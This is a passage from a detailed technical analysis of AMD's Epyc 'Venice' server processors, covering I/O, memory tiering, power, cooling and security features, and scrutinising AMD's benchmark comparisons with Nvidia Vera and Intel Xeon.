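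The faster PCIe 6 link helps most when a GPU has to keep fetching data from the CPU's memory. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 GB. Sending it to a GPU over 16 lanes takes about a second with PCIe 5 and half a second with PCIe 6. AMD tested this on PCIe 5 by streaming the weights of a model of that size, Qwen3-30B, from host memory. StorageReview reports that the link ran at 89 to 95 percent of its maximum bandwidth while the host memory ran below 10 percent of its own, so the link was the bottleneck. A model that fits in the GPU's own memory gains little from the faster link after loading, because it crosses the link only once.

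### Why lane counts differ

Published lane counts for Venice range from 96 to 160 because they refer to different servers.

| Server | PCIe 6 lanes |
|---|---|
| One SP7 processor | 96 |
| Two SP7 processors, full-width link between them | 128 |
| Two SP7 processors, narrower link between them | 160 |
| One SP8 processor | 128 |

AMD lists 96 lanes for the 9996 but 128, rather than 192, for a two-socket server, because each processor uses some of its connections for the link between the sockets. StorageReview reports that some two-socket AI servers reach 160 lanes by narrowing that link, which speeds up access to devices but slows traffic between the processors. ServeTheHome calculated the same totals for Genoa, an earlier Epyc generation, in which each processor had 64 lanes left for other devices with the widest link and 80 with a narrower one.

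StorageReview's specification table also lists 128 lanes for a single SP7 processor, but AMD's product page, which lists 96, is the better source. Before the launch, Wccftech had also reported 96 lanes, plus eight slower PCIe 4 lanes. Xpu.pub gives the figure of 128 lanes for one SP8 processor.

A single-socket Turin server has 128 lanes of PCIe 5. Its Venice replacement has 96 lanes of PCIe 6, with 50% more total bandwidth. The smaller number of lanes matters for a storage server, because 24 drives with four lanes each use all 96 and leave no PCIe 6 lanes for a network card.

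### CXL and added memory

Compute Express Link (CXL) is a second standard that runs over the same lanes as PCIe. With plain PCIe, a program usually has to copy a device's data into main memory before working on it. CXL lets a core read the device's memory with the same instructions it uses for main memory, and the hardware keeps all cached copies consistent. Venice supports CXL 3.1, while AMD listed CXL 2.0 for Turin.

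AMD's white paper on the Epyc 9004 generation described three uses for CXL: giving a server more memory than its module slots hold, letting an accelerator work directly in the CPU's memory, and letting several servers draw on a shared pool. Micron, an American memory maker, points out that CXL can add capacity and bandwidth without the purchase of another processor. It likens CXL memory to the memory attached to the other socket in a two-socket server, which a core can use, but with a longer delay.

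A CXL device on 16 lanes can transfer up to 128 GB/s each way, more than the 102 GB/s of one MRDIMM channel, but those lanes could otherwise connect a GPU.

Two smaller features reduce the work cores do to move data. SDXI moves memory copying and encryption to dedicated circuits, and StorageReview says the encryption would otherwise occupy 30 to 50 cores. Smart Data Cache Injection places incoming network packets straight into a cache, so a core doesn't have to fetch them from main memory.

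### MEXT: using flash as memory

DRAM, the kind of memory chip on these modules, was scarce and expensive when Venice came out. In June 2026 AMD bought MEXT, a startup whose software lets a server run with less DRAM, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD takes over MEXT for memory tiering tech*.

MEXT moves data that programs haven't used recently from DRAM to flash, the type of memory in solid-state drives. In a 2025 presentation, MEXT (2025) put the cost of flash at 95 percent less per bit. It also put a DRAM read at about 100 nanoseconds and a flash read at about 50 microseconds, or 500 times as long. If a fraction m of memory reads has to wait for flash, the average read takes

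(1 − m) × 100 ns + m × 50,000 ns

If one read in 10,000 goes to flash, the average read takes 105 nanoseconds, which would noticeably slow few programs. If one in 1,000 does, the average is 150 nanoseconds, 50% longer than with DRAM alone.

Operating systems have moved idle data to disk for decades, but they generally bring it back only after a program tries to access it. MEXT uses an AI model to predict which pages, or blocks of memory, a program will need next, and returns them to DRAM in advance. According to AMD's *Making Flash Work Like DRAM*, the software requires Linux, a dedicated drive and two CPU cores. AMD recommends it for programs that use more than 64 GB of memory.

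The evidence for its performance comes from MEXT and AMD. Before the purchase, MEXT tested Redis, Memcached and Neo4j databases, some on Amazon's cloud and others on an AMD machine. With half the DRAM plus flash, the databases kept between 94 and 96 percent of their performance with full DRAM. In November 2026, AMD said that more than 100 of its own servers were running with half their DRAM and reaching 95 percent of full performance in certain applications (Roach, 2026, *AMD is running over 100 servers at 50% DRAM capacity with MEXT*). AMD plans to extend this to 2,000 servers in 2027.

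The qualifier "in certain applications" matters because MEXT suits programs that often return to the same part of their data well, but a program that jumps unpredictably across all of its data would wait for flash much more often. Prediction helps little when the next read is close to random. The 2025 tests also predate Venice, so they are better evidence for the method than for any particular result on the new processors.

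AMD's customer support for the MEXT software is at an early stage. AMD asks customers to arrange a trial through a sales representative, who can also confirm whether the software will work on their system. The software isn't specific to Venice, since the startup offered it for Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

A buyer who uses MEXT to halve the DRAM in a Venice server can keep the full bandwidth by choosing smaller modules rather than fewer. Sixteen 32 GB modules hold as much as eight 64 GB modules but fill every memory channel.

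### 600 watts or 400

AMD sells the 256-core Venice with two power limits. The table compares both versions with Turin's 192-core model, using the clock speeds AMD gave in July.

| Model | Power | Watts per core | Base clock | Watts per core per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 9996 | 600 W | 2.34 | 2.55 GHz | 0.92 |
| Epyc 9956 | 400 W | 1.56 | 1.70 GHz | 0.92 |
| Epyc 9965 (Turin) | 500 W | 2.60 | 2.25 GHz | 1.16 |

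Each Venice core uses less power than a Turin core, even in the 600 W model. The comparison is approximate because AMD has replaced its TDP power rating with Default CPU Power, which it defines as the total for the core and I/O dies at the stated performance. AMD considers the two ratings suitable for comparing products.

The two Venice models come out equal in the last column, which is surprising because a lower clock speed normally allows a lower voltage, so power should fall faster than speed. The I/O dies probably explain why it doesn't here, since they need about the same power at either clock speed. If they used an illustrative 100 W in both models, the cores' power would fall by 40 percent, from 500 to 300 W, for a clock speed one third lower. The match may also be less exact than it looks, because ServerNews found that nearly all the SP7 models gained up to about 100 MHz between July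 and November.

On these figures, a data centre could run more threads on the same power with the 9956, but it would get no more total work done if the cores were always busy. With 12 kW for processors, a company could run 20 of the 9996 or 30 of the 9956. The 9956s would have 7,680 cores instead of 5,120, but the same total number of cycles per second. They would also need ten more sockets, plus memory and circuit boards for them.

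Madhu Rangarajan, an AMD vice president, told Itdaily that some customers will buy the 600 W model and cap it at around 400 W in racks whose programs often wait for data. This lets them stock one model for several jobs. He expects companies that build whole racks for agent sandboxes to choose a model designed for lower power.

### Three power settings

Venice has three new settings for dividing up a server's power, which StorageReview describes.

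**Unified Power Provisioning (UPP)** gives the processor and its memory modules one shared power budget. Suppose a server allows 600 W for the processor and 150 W for memory. With separate limits, the processor can't use spare memory power when a program computes a lot but rarely uses memory. With UPP it can, and memory can use spare processor power when a program moves a lot of data. An operator can instead set a lower combined limit and use the power saved for more servers.

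**UBPS** limits power when the processor is partly busy. Normally a processor with few active cores runs them faster, so it may use a lot of power for a small amount of work. UBPS removes that extra speed so that power rises steadily and predictably with load, which makes it easier to plan how many servers a circuit can supply. Operators who prefer the extra speed can turn UBPS off.

**FAST** lets some cores on a processor run at high clock speeds while others run more slowly. A company could run a database that handles customer requests on the fast cores and an overnight backup on the slow ones.

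### Cooling

Chiappetta lists the rise to 600 W among Venice's drawbacks. Nearly all the power a processor uses turns into heat, so two 9996 processors in one server produce about 1,200 W of heat, and the memory, drives and network cards add more. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms, so the fans must move about 67 litres a second to carry away 1,200 W if the air warms by 15 degrees. Two 9956 processors need about 44 litres a second. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so pushing 50 percent more air through the same server takes more than three times the fan power.

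Server makers can leave room for larger heat sinks and fans. Dell, for example, puts two Venice processors in a chassis three rack units (about 13 cm) high.

AMD estimates that a rack with 144 of the 400 W processors would use about 137 kW, of which the processors account for only 58 kW. The rest goes to memory, other parts and losses. AMD's densest example, with 192 processors, uses 269 kW. Air cooling usually reaches its practical limit at a few tens of kilowatts per rack, so racks this dense need liquid cooling. Companies with older, air-cooled rooms can still use Venice if they leave much of each rack empty.

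The SP7 socket may have to handle more heat in future. Before the launch, Mujtaba reported that Taiwan Microloops, a cooling manufacturer, had shown liquid-cooling designs for SP7 processors of 700 to 1,400 W. No Venice model needs that much by default. AMD plans to use SP7 for the next Epyc generation in 2028, so the designs may be meant for later chips.

### Encrypted virtual machines and trusted devices

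A cloud customer's programs run on someone else's computer. The hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, can normally read everything in their memory. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) prevents this by encrypting each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. A small security processor manages the keys and keeps them from the hypervisor. Circuits encrypt and decrypt data on its way to and from the memory modules, so customers don't have to rewrite their programs.

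AMD introduced SEV with the first Epyc processors in 2017 and has since closed several gaps in its protection. One addition encrypts the contents of a virtual machine's registers whenever it stops running. Another, secure nested paging, stops the hypervisor from secretly replacing a page of memory with an older copy or a different page. The hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine runs and can shut it down.

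A GPU or other device outside the encrypted area can't read the virtual machine's memory. Without a trusted link, the program has to copy its data into a shared area that the device can read, and encrypt the data separately to keep it private. TDISP, a protocol for trusted devices, lets the virtual machine check a device's identity and then admit it to the protected area, so the two can exchange data directly over an encrypted link. Turin already had AMD's first version of this. The GPU, network card or drive must also support TDISP, and AMD says the server maker or cloud provider has to enable the security features.

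Researchers have published several attacks on SEV in earlier Epyc generations. Some let a malicious hypervisor exploit flaws in the processor or its firmware, and AMD released updates for many of these. Others required physical access, with the attacker placing a device between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the encrypted traffic. Some of these physical attacks worked because the same data at the same address always encrypted to the same result, which let the attacker recognise repeated values. An update can't easily correct that because the encryption method is part of the hardware.

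The physical attacks are relevant to Venice if it encrypts memory in the same way. StorageReview lists protection against physical and side-channel attacks among Venice's new features, but doesn't specify which attacks it stops. A side-channel attack infers secrets from indirect signs, such as timing or power use. Until researchers test the new chips, customers can rely on SEV more for protection against a prying administrator than against someone who can open the server.

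### Post-quantum cryptography at start-up

When a server starts, a part of the processor called the root of trust checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. An attacker who could forge the first signature could take control before any other security software loaded.

Many such signatures use RSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Venice's root of trust supports both 4,096-bit RSA and post-quantum algorithms, which rely on mathematical problems that researchers expect to resist quantum computers. AMD had to build in post-quantum support from the start because the first check depends on keys and code fixed in the chip, and a server bought in 2026 may still be running in the 2030s.

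StorageReview also lists Level 1 certification, the lowest of four levels, under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Another new feature, Device Provenance, gives each chip a manufacturing history that buyers can verify, which makes it harder for counterfeit or altered processors to enter the supply chain.

The post-quantum algorithms in the root of trust protect only the start-up process. The server's network connections and stored files depend on the encryption in its operating system and applications, which the server's owner has to upgrade separately.

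## AMD's own performance figures

AMD published three rounds of performance figures before Venice became generally available. In June 2026 it estimated from a model that a rack of Venice servers would do 3.3 times the work of a rack of servers using Vera, Nvidia's 88-core server CPU. In July it published application tests and benchmark scores for the Epyc 9996. In September it put the performance of a 9996 server at 2.24 times that of a Vera server on the SPECrate 2026 benchmark.

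The June and September ratios are further apart than they look, because a 100 kW rack holds fewer Venice servers than Vera servers. The June figure implies that each Venice server does about 4.6 times the work of a Vera server, which is twice the September figure.

### What SPECrate measures

SPECrate measures how much work a whole server does when it runs many copies of a program at once. It comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit group whose members include most large chip and server makers. The 2017 integer suite contains ten programs, among them a compiler, a video encoder and a file compressor. The server usually runs one copy per thread, and its score for each program is

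copies × (reference time / time taken)

The reference time is how long an older machine, chosen by SPEC, takes to run one copy. If that machine takes 1,000 seconds and a server finishes 512 copies in 800 seconds, the server scores 640. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ten benchmark scores, found by multiplying them together and taking the tenth root.

The copies that SPECrate runs never exchange data, so on the 9996 they avoid the delays between core dies that slow down a large shared database. SPECrate also doesn't measure network or drive performance, or how quickly a server answers a single request.

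SPECrate scores depend on the compiler as well as the chip. AMD and Intel each make compilers that usually get higher scores from the company's own processors than the open-source GCC does. Scores from different editions of the suite aren't comparable. For example, the two-socket 9996 server scores 4,900 in SPECrate 2017 and 2,070 in SPECrate 2026.

SPEC lets companies quote scores that it hasn't reviewed if they call them estimates. All the Venice scores in AMD's July slides are estimates.

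### The June rack model

AMD presented the model on 9 June in a blog post, AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026), and explained the arithmetic in AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026). It argued that customers fill racks with a fixed power supply, so they should compare how much work fits into 100 kW. The calculation has four steps:

1. AMD took its own earlier results for a server with two Grace processors, the 72-core predecessor of Vera, and multiplied them by 1.63 to stand for two Veras.
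2. It took results for two Epyc 9965 processors and multiplied them by about 1.7 to stand for two 256-core Venice processors.
3. It estimated each server's power from the processors' power ratings and an allowance for other parts. A Venice server came out at 1.41 times the power of a Vera server, so 100 kW supports only 0.71 times as many of them.
4. It multiplied the work per server by the number of servers.

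In the endnotes to its July slides, AMD gives estimated SPECrate 2017 scores of 1,459 for a server with two Vera processors and 4,900 for one with two Venice processors (Epyc 9996). The Venice server's score is 3.36 times as high. Multiplying by 0.71 to convert this to a per-rack ratio gives 2.38, compared with 2.40 in AMD's table.

AMD did the same for five other workloads and took the geometric mean of all six. Vera is 1.0 in every row of the table below. The last column is the Venice rack score divided by 0.71, which gives the ratio between single servers.

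| Workload | Xeon 6980P rack | Epyc 9965 rack | Venice rack | Venice per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 3.4 |
| Business software in Java | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 | 5.3 |
| Web serving (NGINX) | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 | 4.6 |
| In-memory database (Redis) | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 | 4.4 |
| In-memory cache (Memcached) | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 | 4.9 |
| Transactions (MySQL) | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 | 5.7 |
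| Geometric mean | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 | 4.6 |

Four of the Venice scores are Turin scores multiplied by the same constant. For NGINX, Redis, Memcached and MySQL, the Venice rack scores 1.39 times as much as the rack with Turin's Epyc 9965, or about 1.67 times as much per server. Real programs would not all speed up by the same amount. Only SPECrate and Java have different factors, about 1.8 and 1.5 respectively.

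### Where the 1.63 came from

Phoronix, a website that tests hardware on Linux, published the first tests of Vera on 26 May 2026. Vera was 63 percent faster than Grace on average across all the tests, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. AMD had no Vera to test, so it used this average as its conversion factor.

Nvidia tightly limited which benchmarks Phoronix could run and which processors it could compare, according to HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera*. The AMD chip in the comparison, the Epyc 9575F, had 64 cores, although AMD sold Turin models with 128 and 192. In its account of the tests, Nvidia quoted Phoronix's finding that Vera was 10 percent faster on average than the 9575F. Nvidia also reported that a single Vera compiled the Linux kernel in 20 seconds, the fastest result Phoronix had measured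 in that test.

The 1.63 may be too high if Nvidia picked tests that suited Vera, but it may be too low for the workloads in AMD's model. SPECrate can keep every core busy, while some of the programs in Phoronix's average can't. Vera has 22 percent more cores than Grace and runs two threads on each, while Grace runs one, so Vera's advantage should be larger when every thread has work. AMD also applied an average from tests of a single Vera to servers with two processors, which assumes that Grace and Vera gain equally from the second one.

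### Objections to the model

Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia* objected that AMD had not tested the racks it was comparing. It added that performance doesn't rise in proportion to the number of servers, because connections between servers, heat and power all limit it. The connections matter a lot when a hundred servers work on one shared database, but little when they are web servers that each answer their own visitors. Heat and power are a more general problem for AMD's model, since AMD estimated each server's power instead of measuring it.

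AMD's July endnotes compare two racks of servers, both using the same 400 W, 256-core Venice processor, with a rack of Vera. The Venice rack has 2.57 times as many cores per watt as the Vera rack with one manufacturer's servers, and 1.50 times as many with another's. Since the Venice processor is the same in both, the difference comes entirely from the servers around it and from how AMD counted their power.

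HotHardware accepted AMD's argument that rack output matters more than the speed of one chip, but noted that the results for Vera and Venice, the two processors of interest, were modelled, not measured. It also objected that most of the six workloads are standard data-centre benchmarks with little to do with AI. AMD addresses this in its blog post, arguing that agents depend on web servers, databases and caches, so the tests represent the services around an agent. That is reasonable for those services, but none of the six tests runs an agent's own tools.

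AMD acknowledges at the end of the methodology document that the results are a "directional comparison rather than direct measured rack benchmarks". In the blog post, it makes a stronger claim in a section headed "Rack-Level Performance Leadership".

### How long AMD kept using it

AMD repeated the 3.3 figure in its July slides as "up to 3.3x" performance per watt. An endnote describes the same 100 kW limit and six workloads, so this was the June model's result with a new label. In its launch press release, AMD also relied on the June document to claim the most agents per rack. That claim is a comparison of core counts. Within 100 kW, a Venice rack has 2.08 times as many cores as a Vera rack.

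Some of the other headline figures from July are calculations too. AMD calculated "agents per watt" by dividing each processor's thread count by its power rating, without running any agents. The 400 W Venice has 512 threads, or 1.28 per watt, and Arm's 136-core AGI processor has 136 threads at 300 W, or 0.45 per watt. The ratio between them is the basis for AMD's claim of 2.8 times as many agents per watt. For its claim about feeding GPUs faster, AMD scaled up its PCIe 5 measurements to PCIe 6.

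By September AMD had a direct SPECrate comparison with Vera, but larger ratios were still being quoted. The headline of TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026) included "up to 3.4 times". This figure may refer to SPECrate 2017, where AMD's estimates of 4,900 and 1,459 give the same ratio. It is unclear whether AMD still used the 3.3 figure when Venice became generally available in November.

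### The SPEC results

On 21 July, two days before AMD's launch event, Nvidia published a white paper with SPEC CPU 2026 results for Vera. AMD then prepared Venice scores with the same compiler, GCC 15.2, and compared them with Nvidia's results, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. This comparison is much stronger than the June one because Nvidia had an incentive to show Vera at its best. *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* (Roach, 2026) quotes the AMD executive as saying, "I actually thought we were beating them by smaller numbers".

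The table gives AMD's main SPECrate comparisons for servers with two processors. Where a cell has two entries, the first is for the 9996.

| The 9996 against | Suite | Ratio | Compilers | Power per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 9965 | 2017 | 1.79 | AOCC 6.0 / AOCC 5.0 | 600 W / 500 W |
| Xeon 6980P | 2017 | 1.95 | AOCC 6.0 / Intel's published score | 600 W / 500 W |
| Vera | 2017 | 3.36 | AOCC 6.0 / GCC 13, estimated | 600 W / 450 W |
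| Epyc 9965 | 2026 | 1.78 | GCC 15.2 | 600 W / 500 W |
| Xeon 6980P | 2026 | 2.37 | GCC 15.2 | 600 W / 500 W |
| Vera | 2026 | 2.24 | GCC 15.2 | 600 W / 450 W |

AOCC is AMD's own compiler. For SPECrate 2017, AMD tested the Epyc 9996 with MRDIMMs and the Epyc 9965 with ordinary memory modules, both at their top speeds. The July endnotes for SPECrate 2026 list the compiler but not the memory.

AMD's endnotes describe its SPECrate 2026 estimates as "engineering projections", although Tom's Hardware reported that AMD had run the tests. AMD's September white paper reused these July estimates. In *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia*, Tom's Hardware warned that some of the paper's other comparisons with Vera mix data from different sources and different major releases of GCC. It also noted that AMD didn't state how many copies of each program it ran.

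The gain over Turin depends on which Turin score AMD uses. AMD's 1.79 ratio for SPECrate 2017 compares the 9996's score of 4,900 with 2,740, AMD's own figure for the 9965. Its endnotes also cite the best published score for a 9965 server, 3,240, which would make the 9996 1.51 times as fast. Neither ratio is clearly the right one. AMD set up both of its own systems in the same power mode, which makes them comparable, while the 3,240 came from a server maker that had far longer to tune its system. Later Venice servers may also beat 4,900 with more tuning. Until such scores appear, a company that already owns well-tuned Turin servers can expect a gain closer to 51 percent. In outside testing after the launch, Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* found gains of up to 93 percent.

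AMD also compared single cores, using 96-core versions of Venice, and published three different leads over Vera within two months:

| Venice's lead per core | Published | Suite | Basis for Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 times | June | SPECrate 2017 | Estimate in the rack model |
| 1.70 times | July | SPECrate 2017 | GCC 13, estimated |
| 1.2 times | July | SPECrate 2026 | GCC 15.2, from Nvidia's white paper |

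The 1.70 figure is the weakest. It compares a Venice score obtained with AMD's compiler to a Vera score obtained with an old version of GCC. The Vera score of 729.5 for one processor is also exactly half the 1,459 that AMD estimated for two, so it appears to come from the Grace calculation rather than a test of Vera.

The 1.2 figure is much better evidence, but Tom's Hardware reports that AMD ran the 96-core chip at 600 W, 100 W above its default. At 600 W, the Venice server did 1.31 times the work of the Vera server with 1.33 times the rated processor power, so the two were about equally efficient. The 256-core model did 2.24 times the work, also with 1.33 times the power, or about 1.7 times as much work per watt.

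### Application tests

AMD's clearest measurements are its July application tests. *Agentic AI* (2026) covers the services around an AI agent, and the slides add five common business programs. Each test used one processor. The 9996 ran at 600 W with ordinary memory modules at 8,000 MT/s, while the Epyc 9965 and Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P used modules at 6,400 MT/s. The per-core column shows the gain over the 9965 divided by 1.33, because the 9996 has a third more cores.

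| Test | Against Xeon 6980P | Against Epyc 9965 | Against Epyc 9965, per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data pipeline (TPCx-AI) | 3.42 | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| MySQL transactions | 2.63 | 1.62 | 1.22 |
| Redis | 2.91 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Similarity search (FAISS) | 2.38 | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Mixed databases | 2.65 | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| NGINX, in virtual machines | 3.65 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Video encoding (FFmpeg) | 2.67 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
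| Replayed agent sessions | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Encryption (OpenSSL) | 2.51 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| NGINX, earlier test | 2.83 | 1.18 | 0.89 |

For the agent sessions, AMD gave a leading AI model a set of tasks, recorded the commands it issued and replayed them without the model. The recordings cover software development, text compression, security, image editing and document processing. AMD ran all five kinds at once and added sessions until the processor could do no more. This test is closer to an agent sandbox than anything in the June model, but it measures only how many sessions a processor finishes per second, not how long each one takes.

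The set-up can make a large difference to NGINX results. The 9996 handled 28.8 million requests a second in the earlier test and 38.5 million, or 34 percent more, in the later one, for which AMD divided the processor among many small web servers in virtual machines. The 9965, the Xeon and Amazon's Graviton5 improved by only 2 to 4 percent between the two tests. One possible reason is that a few large web servers could not use all 512 threads, while many small ones could. A customer who moves a large program to Venice without dividing it up might see only the smaller gain from the earlier test.

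AMD's FAISS result for Graviton5 also looks odd, because the 9996 was 6.3 times as fast in that test but only about twice as fast with the mixed databases. FAISS finds similar items by comparing long lists of numbers, and its speed depends heavily on code written for a particular type of processor. Graviton5 uses Arm instructions, so the result may reflect how well the software suits the chip more than how fast the chip is.

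AMD had twice as many cores as Intel in every test, so a ratio of 2.5 means about 25 percent more work per core. The Xeon also had slower memory than the 8,800 MT/s modules it supports. AMD did use memory at that speed when it ran GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model, on two-processor servers without GPUs, and the 9996 was then only 1.37 times as fast. The model's speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so AMD's 192-core Turin ran it just 8 percent faster than the 128-core Turin, which has the same memory. Venice's extra memory channels therefore help more here than its extra cores.

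### A third more work per core

In SPECrate 2026 the 9996 does 1.78 times the work of the Epyc 9965. Part of that comes from having 256 cores instead of 192, and dividing by the ratio of the core counts leaves the gain for each core:

1.78 / (256/192) = 1.335

Each Venice core therefore does about a third more work than a Turin core, with every core busy. AMD's claim of 20 percent more instructions per clock would explain a factor of 1.20. The base clock rose from 2.25 to 2.55 GHz, or by 13 percent. Together they give

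1.20 × 1.13 = 1.36

which is slightly more than the measured gain. On these numbers, IPC supplies roughly three-fifths of the improvement per core and clock speed two-fifths.

That split is approximate because AMD doesn't give the cores' clock speeds during the test. Both chips probably ran above their base clocks for some of the programs.

Memory isn't a separate factor because IPC already includes the gains from larger caches and faster memory. The application tests suggest that these gains are large. AMD ran those tests with ordinary memory modules, and the average gain per core across the five groups of agent-related tests was only about 13 percent, compared with 34 percent for the SPECrate 2017 score, which used MRDIMMs. Some of that difference must come from the programs themselves, but a buyer who chooses ordinary modules may not get a third more work per core.

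Each core in the 9996 also gets about 10 percent less power than a core in the 9965. The 2 nm process lets the cores run faster on less power, but perhaps not in every program. OpenSSL keeps a core's arithmetic units busy and rarely waits for memory, so it draws a lot of power and gains little from a larger cache. Its speed per core fell by 3 percent, but should have risen if the cores had run 13 percent faster in that test, as the base clocks suggest.

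### Why the lead over Vera halved

The June model implies that a Venice server does about 4.6 times the work of a Vera server (3.30 / 0.71), while the September figure is 2.24 times. The choice of workloads accounts for a little under half of this gap, in proportional terms. The June model averages six workloads, but the September figure covers only SPECrate, where Venice has its smallest lead in the June model, at 3.4 times per server.

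The rest of the difference comes from Vera's score relative to the other processors. In SPECrate 2017, with AMD's estimate for Vera, an Epyc 9965 server does 1.88 times the work of a Vera server. In SPECrate 2026, with Nvidia's own result, it does only 1.26 times as much. The Xeon 6980P goes from 1.7 times Vera's score to slightly below it. The workloads can't explain the difference, because both remaining numbers are SPECrate scores, although from different editions. AMD's estimate of Venice isn't the cause either, because Venice's lead over the 9965 is almost the same in both editions, at 1.79 and 1.78, and the 1.67 that AMD assumed for Redis and MySQL was close to the 1.62 it later measured.

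The remaining gap has two likely causes, which AMD's figures don't separate. One is that Vera may be much more than 1.63 times as fast as Grace when all its threads are busy. To explain the whole gap, it would have to be about 2.5 times as fast, or twice as fast per core, which would be a large gain for one generation even with a second thread on each core. The other is the change in compilers. In SPECrate 2017, AMD's chips used AMD's compiler and Vera's score came from GCC, while in SPECrate 2026 they all used GCC 15.2.

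Putting the September ratio into AMD's rack model gives a more cautious estimate:

2.24 × 0.71 = 1.59

If AMD's power estimates are right, a 100 kW rack of Venice would do about 1.6 times the work of a rack of Vera on SPECrate 2026. Venice's lead could be larger on web servers and databases, as it was in the June model, but AMD's scores for Vera on those programs also depend on the 1.63 figure.

### Nvidia's and Intel's answers

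Neither Nvidia nor Intel appears to have responded directly to the Venice figures. Nvidia's closest thing to a reply is its July white paper, published six weeks after the rack model. Quartz (2026) reported that the paper showed Vera ahead of AMD's Epyc 9755 in integer performance in a comparison of two-processor servers. Like AMD, Nvidia called its SPEC results unofficial.

Nvidia's result is consistent with AMD's because the companies used different Turin models, each choosing the one that suited its case. Nvidia compared Vera with the 128-core Epyc 9755, while AMD's comparisons use the 192-core model. Nvidia's score for two Veras is 925, and AMD's ratios imply about 1,160 for two 192-core Turins.

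Intel could make a similar complaint. Futurum's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* pointed out that AMD's rack model used the 128-core Xeon 6980P and left out Intel's 288-core Xeon 6+. Intel has proposed its own CPU rack, built with the manufacturer Foxconn, that holds 36,864 cores. That would match the "more than 36,000" AMD promised in June for a Venice rack, but AMD raised the number in its July slides to between 43,008 and 49,152, depending on the server maker. Core counts are a poor measure of work across such different designs, because each core in the 288-core Xeon is smaller than a Venice core and runs one thread instead of two.

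## What outside tests found

Tom's Hardware published benchmarks of two Venice models on 10 November 2026, the day the SP7 range became generally available. One test system had two Epyc 9996 processors, with 512 cores and 1,024 threads in all, and was up to 93 percent faster than the previous generation. The other model, the Epyc 9686F, has 96 of the larger, faster Zen 6 cores and beat Nvidia's Vera.

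Only selected partners had Venice processors before launch day, so the test systems very probably came from AMD or a server maker working with it. This is normal for reviews published at launch and doesn't make the measurements wrong. But the supplier usually chooses the sample and sets up the machine, so tests on servers that customers have bought would be a useful check.

Some of the other launch coverage contains benchmarks that aren't independent. The figures in the benchmark chapter of Rißka's ComputerBase article, for example, are AMD's own.

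### How large a gain the hardware allows

The 93 percent gain is a maximum, so it is consistent with AMD's claim of a 79 percent gain on SPECrate 2017, averaged over ten programs. It also exceeds the best result in AMD's July application tests against Turin's Epyc 9965, a 73 percent gain in an AI data pipeline.

A gain of this size is plausible from the specifications. Compared with two Epyc 9965 processors, two 9996s have 1.33 times as many cores and a base clock 1.13 times as high. Multiplying these by the gain in instructions per clock (IPC) gives a rough limit for a program that keeps every core busy:

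| IPC gain | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.33 × 1.13 × 1.20 = 1.81 |
| 27 percent | 1.33 × 1.13 × 1.27 = 1.92 |
| 31 percent | 1.33 × 1.13 × 1.31 = 1.98 |

Rißka reports that in November AMD claimed IPC gains of about 20 percent for ordinary applications, 31 percent for AI-focused ones and 27 percent on average. If 27 percent is a simple average, nearly two thirds of the programs in it must be AI-focused. A company that mostly runs ordinary software should therefore expect a gain closer to 20 percent.

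The table doesn't apply to programs limited by memory bandwidth. With ordinary modules, a Venice server has 67 percent more bandwidth than a Turin server, and with MRDIMMs it has 167 percent more. A pure bandwidth test could show either gain on the same processors, depending on the memory installed.

The 93 percent figure is also unlikely to be a SPECrate 2017 gain over a well-tuned Turin server. A gain that large over the best published 9965 result AMD cites would give a score of about 6,250, far above the 4,900 AMD estimates for two 9996s.

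### How AMD measured IPC

Companies usually measure IPC by comparing one core with another at the same clock speed. AMD instead compared 16 active Zen 6c cores on one core die (CCD) with 16 standard Zen 5 cores on two CCDs. Mike Clark, who has worked on every generation of Zen, explained the method at AMD's November event. Rißka says companies usually abandon the standard method only when another gives a larger number.

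AMD's method affects how much cache each core can use. If all of the Zen 6c die's L3 cache stayed on while half its cores were off, each active core had 8 MB, twice as much as each Zen 5 core had and twice as much as each core has in a fully loaded 9996. The 16 Zen 6c cores could also exchange data within one die, while the Zen 5 cores sometimes had to go through the I/O die.

However, a 9996 core also has twice as much L3 cache as one of the Epyc 9965's dense cores, the same ratio as in AMD's test. Rißka acknowledges that no multi-core comparison of the two generations would be entirely fair, because their dies have different numbers of cores and amounts of cache.

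### The October leak

An outside estimate of the IPC gain appeared in October 2026, when someone ran Geekbench 7 on an Epyc 9996. Geekbench runs short tests and gives one score for a single core and another for the whole processor. HXL, an enthusiast who often finds leaked results, spotted the entry. Another enthusiast, 326powah, compared it with a Ryzen 7 9700X, an eight-core Zen 5 desktop processor, running at the same clock speed. The Venice core was 24 percent faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5*.

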